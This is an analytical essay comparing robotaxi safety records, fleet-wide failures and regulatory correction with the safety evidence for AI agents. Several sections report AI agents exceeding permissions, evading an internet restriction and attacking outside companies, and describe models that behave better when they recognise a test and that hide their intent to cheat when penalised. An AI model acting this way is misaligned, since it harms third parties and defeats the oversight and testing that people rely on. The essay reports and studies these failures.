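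The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites during the summer. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. It did so because the model didn't reliably keep to what it had permission to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Unlike the AI in Bostrom's story, GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests.

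### Whether more capable models behaved better

The best direct comparison comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates models. Its researchers put an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network with OpenAI's protections against hacking switched off. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. The older and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

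This result doesn't prove that Astra was more inclined to misbehave, although it looks like the reverse of "smarter is safer". A successful attack depends on both the model's willingness to try and its ability to succeed. If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, with Sol succeeding in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, the results would almost exactly match the institute's. Sol would then have the better record because it was less capable, as Omohundro warned might happen. Either way, the people whose systems were attacked would be worse off with Astra.

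Anthropic described its tests of Claude Mythos Preview in a system card (April 2026). It called the model the best-aligned it had released on nearly every measure, meaning that the model most consistently acted as people intended. The company also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment risk so far. A more capable model gets harder jobs and more freedom, so its rare failures can do more harm. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, it does five times as much damage in total.

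This makes it hard to say in general whether smarter models are safer. In ordinary use, people may notice that each version makes fewer mistakes and follows instructions better. Evaluators who give the same models difficult tasks and powerful tools may see worse behaviour. Someone who heard only from ordinary users could wrongly conclude, like the people in Bostrom's story, that smarter models are safer, even if every report was accurate.

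### When a model recognises a test

Robotaxis' safety records come from driving on real streets, and there is no reason for a car to drive more carefully because its crashes are being counted. Developers judge general models largely by tests, but the models can often recognize when they are being tested, so they may behave more safely in tests than in real use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and conversations from both and asked models to classify each one. For a random pair of one test and one real example, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Both the model and people did better when the task involved taking actions than when it was only a conversation. Newer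 models may well be better at this.

A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's reasoning also referred more often to the possibility that it was being tested. When the researchers altered the reasoning to remove these references, the model acted covertly more often, so part of the improvement depended on the model recognising a possible test.

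A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model completes 300 tests without misbehaving. If it treated them all as real, then by the 3/*n* rule its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 3/300, or 1%. But if it recognised 80% of them, and always behaves well when it recognises a test, only 60 tests were informative and the upper limit rises to 3/60, or 5%. If it recognised all of them, the record provides no upper limit. Developers usually don't know what share of tests a model recognised, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

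The Hugging Face attack shows that recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. The agents apparently knew that someone was scoring them, and they attacked another company partly for that reason. Test results may therefore exaggerate how well a model behaves elsewhere, or include bad behaviour caused by an incentive that exists only in tests. Testing is still useful, because a model that breaks into an outside company during a test has shown that it is able to do so and sometimes will. Evaluators can also compare a model's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in ordinary work.

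### What carries over from cars to AI agents

The same statistical methods apply fully to AI agents. To show that its agents rarely misbehave, a company needs a count of incidents, a count of the occasions on which one could have happened, and a fair comparison. Waymo publishes all three. AI companies have disclosed incidents, but outsiders don't know how many similar tasks their agents finished without trouble. Four hacking incidents at Anthropic would be a much higher rate in a thousand comparable runs than in ten million.

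Some of what makes Waymo's record reassuring doesn't carry over to general agents. Waymo's cars do one job, and Atlanta's streets are similar enough to Phoenix's that experience in one city is useful in the other. A general agent may both fix spreadsheets and manage a company's servers, and a thousand successes with spreadsheets are poor evidence that it will manage the servers safely. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a new model may differ from the last far more than a car does after a software update.

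Agents' mistakes are also less independent. When 700 copies of an AI join an attack, their choices to join aren't 700 separate decisions, because the copies are similar and communicate with one another. Likewise, a million copies that behave well on the same day don't provide a million independent trials. An AI company's evidence about group behaviour builds up more like Waymo's evidence about fleet-wide failures than like Waymo's evidence about crashes.

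The incidents of 2026 count against Bostrom's idea of AI turning against people without warning. People have seen agents exceed their permissions, coordinate without authorisation and attack outsiders, long before any AI could take over the world. A regulator would now have to ignore a great deal of recent evidence to conclude that smarter AI is always safer.

But the warnings come only from systems that were caught, so the list of incidents would leave out any system that hid its behavior better. The agents also seem to have been pursuing test scores, with little sign that they were biding their time. So the incidents show that models can pursue the wrong goals, which supports Bostrom's premise about conflicting goals. They also make it less likely that every dangerous system will look safe until the end.

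Developers could make a safety record less reliable by training against the misbehaviour they detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote its intention to cheat in its reasoning. When they penalised it for these thoughts, it learned to leave them out and often went on cheating. A company that trains its agents until the visible incidents stop will have a cleaner record, but it won't know whether the agents have stopped misbehaving or have become harder to catch.

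## Whether failures of deployed systems can reach catastrophic size

One robotaxi crash can kill a few people. A catastrophe would require many machines failing at once, a failure spreading into other systems, or a failure in a machine that controls something far more dangerous than a car.

### Many failures with one cause

Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a 0.001 chance of breaking down on any given day, independently of the others. On average, one car stops each day, and ten or more stop on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. Now suppose the cars stop only when a network they all depend on fails, and the network has the same 0.001 chance of failing each day. The average is still one stopped car a day, but no car stops on most days, and all 1,000 stop together about once every 2.7 years.

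Real fleets have both kinds of fault. Engineers describe the mixture by the share of each machine's failures that come from a common cause:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Average cars stopped per day | Time between stoppages of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Practically never |
| 1% | 1 | 274 years |
| 10% | 1 | 27 years |
| All | 1 | 2.7 years |

If a company publishes only its average number of breakdowns, readers can't tell which of these rows describes it. The difference matters because one tow truck can handle one stopped car a day, but no city keeps enough tow trucks on standby to clear 1,000 cars at once.

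### San Francisco, December 2025

The San Francisco stoppage began when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city. Fortune (2025) reports that 130,000 customers lost power at one point. Waymo's cars were in working order, but they all followed the rule about confirming dark traffic lights with remote staff, and a single group of staff answered all their requests.

A shared group of staff can cope well until demand passes a threshold. Suppose 70 agents handle requests from driverless cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, cars wait very little. At 160, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits more than four minutes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a backlog of this kind, though the company hasn't published the real figures. Waymo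 eventually paused the service, told the cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves.

According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages, which is more plausible because Waymo had only a little over 2,500 cars in five metropolitan areas that month. The count probably includes cars that stopped several times. Many of the stops may have been short, since KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes cars that stood still for two minutes or more. Waymo knew of 62 cars that its own crews or tow trucks had to retrieve.

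The cars stalled by the blackout delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire behind the blackout. A 911 dispatcher waited 53 minutes for an answer on Waymo's emergency line. Neither SFCTA nor KQED reports a death from these delays, but they could easily have been fatal on a worse day. Cyprus Mail quoted Koopman as saying, "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem."

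### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. A traffic officer said 100 or more cars had stopped. Police said the next day that a "system failure" was the cause, that passengers had got out safely, and that nobody was hurt, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The doors would open, but some passengers hesitated to get out because of heavy traffic, and local media reported that some were trapped inside for nearly two hours.

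A later account differs in several ways. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published 100 days after the stoppage, puts the number of stopped cars at 80 to 100 and reports that several drivers ran into the back of them. It attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal-risk stop in each car. It also reports that passengers got no effective help from the emergency button or the phone in the back seat.

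The two accounts of the harm can both be true, because a rear-end collision doesn't always injure anyone. The cause is less certain, because the police said only that they were still investigating, and the column names no source for its explanation. A lost connection would explain why many cars stopped within a short time, but it would also have to explain why most didn't. Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so only about a tenth of them stopped. Perhaps the others were parked or used a different part of the network.

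If the column is right, the software in each car did what its designers intended. Stopping is usually sensible for one car that has lost contact with its base, since the drivers behind can go round it. But it is dangerous when 100 cars do it on elevated roads and ring roads. Engineers who test cars one at a time could easily miss this.

Waymo has had smaller stoppages since. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes how crowds and closed roads trapped about a dozen of its cars in San Francisco after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, until some ran out of battery power. In November, floods stalled at least two cars there. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026) notes that Waymo had tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet before it paused the service.

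### How many stopped cars would block a city

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) simulates an attack that disables many cars at once, to find out when the stopped cars would leave no way through, even for an ambulance.

Take a two-lane road 1 km long, with *n* disabled cars at random positions in each lane. Two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes block the road if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, because no other car can then squeeze between them. For any one pair, the chance of this is about 2.8%. There are *n*² pairs, so the chance that at least one of them blocks the road is

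1 − (1 − 0.028)^(*n*²)

On a two-lane road, three disabled cars in each lane would block the road about 22% of the time. With six in each lane the chance is 64%, and with twelve it is 98%. Adding a third lane, also with six disabled cars, lowers the chance from 64% to about 15%, because three cars would have to line up.

The researchers applied the calculation to a street map of Manhattan. They closed each street at random according to its own probability and checked which junctions drivers could still reach. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces, cutting off parts of the city from hospitals and fire stations. That is around 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's roads, or 30% of the cars there in moderate traffic.

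Manhattan has roughly 800 km of streets. If they average two and a half lanes, the threshold is about 26,000 stopped cars. Waymo had 4,000 cars across all its cities in October 2026, and even its reported target of 20,000 would be too few if every car stopped in Manhattan. In the simulation, more than 95% of streets stayed open when fewer than about 2,500 cars were disabled. But fewer cars than the threshold can still cut off part of a city. In one run, 2,500 disabled cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

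Private cars with internet connections are a larger concern than robotaxis because there are so many of them. The four biggest carmakers each accounted for around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues calculated that disabling every car from one of these makers at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up the street network. With two makers, the chance was over 95%. Dividing the cars among 20 separate networks would reduce the risk from an attack on any one of them to less than 10%.

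These figures aren't a strict upper limit. The model places disabled cars at random, while robotaxis gather where passengers are. It also leaves out the jams that build up behind an obstacle, and a second simulation found that traffic slowed at densities well below the threshold. On the other hand, people can push a car aside or drive on the pavement, and the model doesn't estimate how long the roads would stay blocked.

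Suppose that, in the worst case, a large city was impassable for a day. If it had 1,000 medical emergencies that day and delays turned 3% of them into deaths, 30 people would die. That would be a disaster for the city but far short of mass death on a national scale. An earthquake or large fire on the same day could make the death toll many times higher, but most of those deaths would be due to the earthquake or fire.

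Cars that attackers steered at people would be more dangerous than cars that stopped. Even if every Waymo in service killed one person before anyone could intervene, far more than an attacker could expect, about 4,000 people would die. If a carmaker can send new software to five million private cars overnight, one death for every 100 cars would mean 50,000 deaths. The number of cars one company controls therefore limits the harm more than the intelligence of the software does.

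### When one failure causes the next

A common-cause failure is a single fault that reaches many machines directly, whereas in a cascade each failure causes others. Stopped cars cascade only weakly, because one stopped car doesn't make a distant car stop. Failures can cascade more strongly in financial markets, which are much more tightly linked.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund company began selling about $4.1 billion of contracts whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It had set its program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. A joint report by the staffs of the two American market regulators, published that September, found that high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they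 traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their own holdings. According to the report, this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

The fall spread from the contracts to the shares behind them because other firms' programs compared the two prices and sold the shares. Many trading systems then paused automatically, as their owners had designed them to do when prices moved strangely. Each pause protected one firm, but as in Wuhan, the precaution did harm when many machines took it together. The pauses removed most of the buyers, and some shares of well-known companies sold for a cent.

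The fall ended when the exchange where the contracts traded automatically halted trading for five seconds, as its rules required if the next orders would move the price too far. When trading resumed, buyers returned, and most prices had recovered within about 20 minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader whose fake orders had pushed prices down that day. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though economists disagree about how much he contributed to the fall.

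Regulators then extended such halts, known as circuit breakers, to individual shares. They also changed the market-wide rules, so trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. This happened four times in March 2020, and the market reopened each time. Circuit breakers can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 they halted trading nearly 1,300 times in individual shares and funds, and traders struggled to price a fund when some of the shares it held weren't trading.

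A circuit breaker works for a market because trading can stop for five seconds without much harm, and exchanges can cancel trades afterwards. A power grid can't pause, because supply has to match demand at every moment, and the harm from a blackout, like the harm from a collision, can't be undone. In August 2003 an alarm program at an Ohio electricity company failed without anyone noticing, and the company's operators didn't realise that they were losing power lines. The resulting cascade cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A later study estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

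The program only raised alarms, but its failure helped black out parts of two countries. The blackout fell far short of a catastrophe, mainly because most people had electricity again within two days. An outage of several months would be far more dangerous, since water pumps, hospitals and food storage need power. To cause one, a failure would probably have to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, such as large transformers.

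Products in people's homes could also disturb a grid if one company's software controlled enough of them, though the danger depends at least as much on the grid's protections as on the devices. In 2018 Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor simulated an attacker who switched on many air conditioners at once. In a model of the Polish grid, a sudden 1% rise in demand caused a cascade of failures that cut off 86% of consumption. A year later Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick replied with a model of a North American grid that included more of its automatic protections. In that model, such an attack could force operators to disconnect some customers, but a complete blackout was much harder to cause.

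### What a narrow system would need

How much harm a narrow system can do depends mostly on what it controls. The Boeing 737 MAX had a program that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. Faulty sensor readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The program was much simpler than a robotaxi's software, but it controlled aircraft that each carried more than 100 people and couldn't stop in mid-flight. Every aircraft of the type had the same design fault, and regulators grounded them all after the second crash.

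No civilian vehicle carries enough people for one accident to be a catastrophe. To cause one, a narrow system would need control over something that can already kill on a very large scale, such as nuclear weapons, or links to services that a whole country needs. Richards and colleagues wrote about an example of the first possibility, an automatic strike system.

A missile-warning program has the narrow job of deciding whether sensor readings indicate an attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, probably because its sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. In 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning screens show missiles that didn't exist. In both cases, a launch would have required people to act on the warning, and they had reasons to doubt it.

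Better software would raise fewer false alarms, but people might also trust it more. Suppose an old system gives one false alarm a year and officers believe one in 1,000 of them. They will believe a false alarm about once in 1,000 years. If a new system gives one false alarm a decade, but officers have come to rely on it and believe one in 20, they will believe a false alarm about once in 200 years. The risk is then five times higher, even though the new system gives a tenth as many false alarms.

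This is close to Bostrom's argument, except that the machine has no hidden goals and never becomes more dangerous itself. The result depends on how much officers' trust in the system grows. If they believed one false alarm in 200 from the new system, the risk would be half what it was before. Commanders can also keep the risk down by requiring confirmation from radar or another source, but this only helps if the second source doesn't share software or data with the first. Otherwise, both could fail for the same reason.

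In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement covers only the decision itself, so governments can still use AI to produce the warnings, maps and summaries that a leader would see before deciding. A leader with ten minutes to act may have little other information.

Some of that advice could come from general models. In a 2024 experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of countries in simulated crises. All five sometimes escalated in hard-to-predict ways, and in rare cases a model launched a nuclear strike. A war game with invented countries is weak evidence of what a model would advise in a real crisis, and its users would also have other advisers. The experiment more strongly supports requiring much more testing before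 anyone connects such a model to weapons.

General agents can also reach machines that their designers never connected them to. OpenAI's agents got from a test environment into Hugging Face on their own. The software in a robotaxi can affect only what its designers connected it to, unless an attacker gets in. An engineer can therefore list a narrow system's connections and cut the dangerous ones, but such a list is much less informative for an agent that can break into computers.

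### How severe recorded incidents have been

Several organisations keep databases of harm involving AI. The Stanford AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). Abraham, Chen and colleagues point out that a count can rise because people use AI more or because journalists report on it more (*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026). The increase therefore doesn't mean that each use of AI became more dangerous.

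Most recorded incidents are minor. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents that a team at MIT had rated from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and only ten were rated 5. Malicious actors accounted for 567 incidents, and failures and limitations of the AI itself accounted for 314. A 2018 entry about airline passengers and crew, apparently the Boeing case, was rated 4 for direct physical harm.

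Abraham and colleagues looked at 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2014 and early 2025. By one measure, the effect on national security, 44% were negligible, 52% minor and 4% substantial, and none were severe. The incidents include crashes in which people died, but a death on the road could count as minor by this measure.

Databases also rate incidents one at a time. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. One image might rate a 2 or 3, and the whole episode a 4 or 5. Harm that builds up slowly, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, could therefore appear in a database as many incidents with low ratings.

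Even perfect ratings would leave a harder problem, which is how to estimate the chance of an event much larger than any so far. For many kinds of disaster, including earthquakes and wars, the largest events are far larger than the typical one. Researchers often describe this with a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size *x* is proportional to

*x*^(−*a*)

If deaths from AI failures followed such a law and *a* were 1, one in 1,000 failures at least as deadly as the Boeing crashes would kill at least 346,000 people. If *a* were 2, only one in a million would. Estimating *a* requires many deadly incidents, and the databases contain few. *RiskNet* (2026) found a similar pattern in a very large collection of news reports about AI, but it measured how many reports each incident received, and an embarrassing chatbot can get more coverage than a fatal crash.

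A forecast based on a power law is also reliable only if future failures come from the same sort of systems as past ones. Nearly all the recorded incidents involve products that could harm only a limited number of people at a time. If a government gave an AI system a role in launching its missiles, thousands of reports about fraud, faulty chatbots and stalled cars would be almost useless for estimating the worst that system could do.

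## Whether people and institutions can still correct course

Slow deployment makes AI safer only if people notice faults and can correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on this, as does Richards and colleagues' hope that people will step in at each stage of automation. Bostrom expects a good safety record to make people ignore warnings, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will notice the problem but lack the power to fix it. Robotaxis provide the best public record of such corrections.

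### Cruise in 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco detected a collision and began to pull over, dragging a pedestrian who was trapped underneath. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the rules it used, which let the DMV act immediately if it judges a company's cars unsafe or finds that the company has misrepresented safety information.

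The DMV's second ground for pulling Cruise's permits was that the company had withheld part of a video of the crash. Officials said Cruise had first shown them only the part before the dragging, but Cruise denied this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023). In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000. The DMV had always had the power to stop the cars, but it relied partly on Cruise for evidence that it should.

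California's DMV could suspend Cruise's service only within the state, and Cruise at first planned to continue elsewhere. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide to rebuild public trust, as the Los Angeles Times' *Cruise sidelines entire U.S. robotaxi fleet to focus on rebuilding 'public trust'* (2023) reports. General Motors had already lost $1.9 billion on Cruise that year, and it gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. The suspension therefore had effects far beyond the DMV's authority, though the losses must have made it easier for General Motors to quit.

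### Waymo's repairs

A software update released in August 2025 caused Waymo's trouble with school buses, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses, and the update changed how they predicted what other road users would do. The software could then treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on.

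The first known case of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus happened on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after they noticed their cars were passing more school buses, and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA had meanwhile opened an investigation because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

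Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools in the meantime. Austin's school district could record violations with its bus cameras, but Texas law leaves the regulation of driverless cars to the state.

The violations continued after the repair, and NHTSA opened its new inquiry on 6 November 2026. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The later incidents may have had several causes, since in at least one, a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer.

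Waymo found it harder to fix how its cars handled freeway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled about 3,900 cars in June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* says the rides resumed in July. In November three more cars entered closed roadworks, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

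California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The DMV pointed out that the new incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's repairs (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, and it was still working on the repair (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

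Waymo could still provide more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets under the freeway ban. Regulators can impose such a ban more easily because it removes the part of a service that has failed without closing the rest. The ban still hurts the company. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman says that Waymo needs freeways for airport trips, and he welcomes the ban as firmer than earlier responses.

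### Baidu and the Chinese standard

Baidu suspended its robotaxi service throughout Wuhan on 1 April 2026, the day after its cars stopped in traffic. EFE's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), citing unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg, reports that three government bodies then ordered a safety review and that China stopped issuing permits across the industry. Companies could keep running the cars they had, but they couldn't add more, start new trials or expand to other cities. The review ended in late June, and some cities had begun granting permits again by 23 July.

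On 3 August 凤凰网 reported that people could order Baidu's cars again in three districts of Wuhan. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) describes them as outlying areas with simpler traffic. A month after service resumed, Baidu still hadn't published the cause of the failure or what it had changed. Waymo's recall reports in the US give outsiders dates, causes and a description of each repair, so they can at least ask why a repair didn't work.

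China has also drafted a mandatory national standard that addresses the suspected cause. According to 凤凰网, the draft submitted for approval, completed on 16 June, requires a car's own software to respond reasonably when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. The effect will depend on what counts as reasonable, including whether the software may stop the car in a traffic lane, as happened in Wuhan.

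In these cases, somebody usually limited the cars quickly, but a lasting repair took much longer:

| Fault | First limit on the cars | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | After 22 days | Service ended the next year |
| Waymo and school buses, September 2025 | None, but repairs began after 44 days | New federal inquiry almost a year after the repair |
| Baidu stoppage in Wuhan, March 2026 | Next day | Partial return after four months |
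| Waymo and freeway roadworks, April 2026 | About a month | Same kind of fault in November |
| Waymo and flooded roads, April 2026 | Same day | Service paused in two states in May |

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted driving near roads likely to flood on the day it learned that its cars could enter flooded streets, and decided on a recall four days later. Its cars were still entering flooded streets in May. A fast correction can therefore fail, and a regulator that accepts the first repair may have to act again.

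### How AI companies responded in 2026

No regulator had licensed the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so most of the response was up to OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

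The second pause was broader. After an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access in September, OpenAI stopped other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI makes that judgment itself, whereas Waymo has to convince the DMV before it returns to California's freeways.

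After its own hacking incidents, Anthropic also halted hacking tests with outside organisations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

Six months earlier, Anthropic had removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The summer's pause shows that Anthropic can still stop risky work without the pledge, but outsiders can no longer use the pledge to predict whether it will. The new condition also makes a pause least likely when competition is closest.

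In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Such evaluators would make it harder to hide a fault, even if they could not order the company to stop.

Governments had less power over technology companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic than over robotaxi operators. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with both companies and four others. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

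California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require a permit to develop or release a model, so the state can't use a permit to restrict OpenAI the way it did with Waymo, which it took off its freeways six days after the roadworks incident.

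The European Union comes closest to having such a power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require its maker to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face had never been released, so a power to withdraw a model from the market might have come too late.

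### Why the two records differ

Part of the difference is that outsiders can see what a robotaxi does. School buses carry cameras, police write citations, and another road user's video of a Waymo passing the highway patrol spread widely online. The records of what an AI agent did are mostly on its maker's computers. The public learned of Anthropic's first three break-ins only months after the tests had begun. Hugging Face could see that someone was attacking it, but OpenAI's records were needed to establish whose agents were responsible.

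A licence also shifts some of the burden of proof onto the company. The DMV only had to find that Waymo's cars posed an unacceptable risk, not that one would kill a road worker, and Waymo must now show that its cars can handle roadworks. When a company needs no permit, a government that wants to stop it usually has to show first that it broke a law, and uncertainty about the risk favours the company.

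A licence for a general model would be harder to write than one for a robotaxi. Roads divide easily into freeways and streets, but a model's uses are harder to separate, because the same model can write a letter or attack a server. Regulators could instead license what the model has access to, such as the internet or a company's computers, much as they license which roads a robotaxi can use. That would help only if the model couldn't get around the restrictions.

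A long pause can put a company far behind its competitors. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a company that stops for two weeks while its rivals continue will fall about 8% behind them. If it stops for six months, its rivals will be able to handle tasks almost three times as long as it can. This may help explain why companies that had dropped a promise to stop, or never made one, were still able to pause for a few weeks.

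China's freeze on robotaxi permits avoided this problem because it made every company stop expanding at once. No government can impose such a freeze on general AI worldwide. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". But the United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). A warning through that channel could help the other country respond, but it wouldn't oblige either to stop.

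It also helped that almost nobody depended on robotaxis. When Cruise stopped, its passengers could take a taxi or drive. If robotaxis had replaced most of a city's taxi drivers, the same suspension would have stranded people and put officials under pressure to lift it. Correcting course is therefore easiest early on, while people still do the work and know how.

### Whether people keep their skills

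*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 study of Polish doctors by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, suggests that people can lose skill quickly. Doctors use colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. Four centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

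The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

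The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. But the researchers didn't randomly choose which doctors would get the AI, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it three months earlier. If the AI helped, as it has in most randomised trials, something besides lost skill, such as workload or a different mix of patients, probably lowered the figures. The study is a good reason to test for deskilling, but weaker evidence of how much occurred.

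Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence that people follow bad advice. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer that pointed out important events. When the computer missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Both groups had the same instrument readings, so the students with the computer had apparently stopped checking them as carefully.

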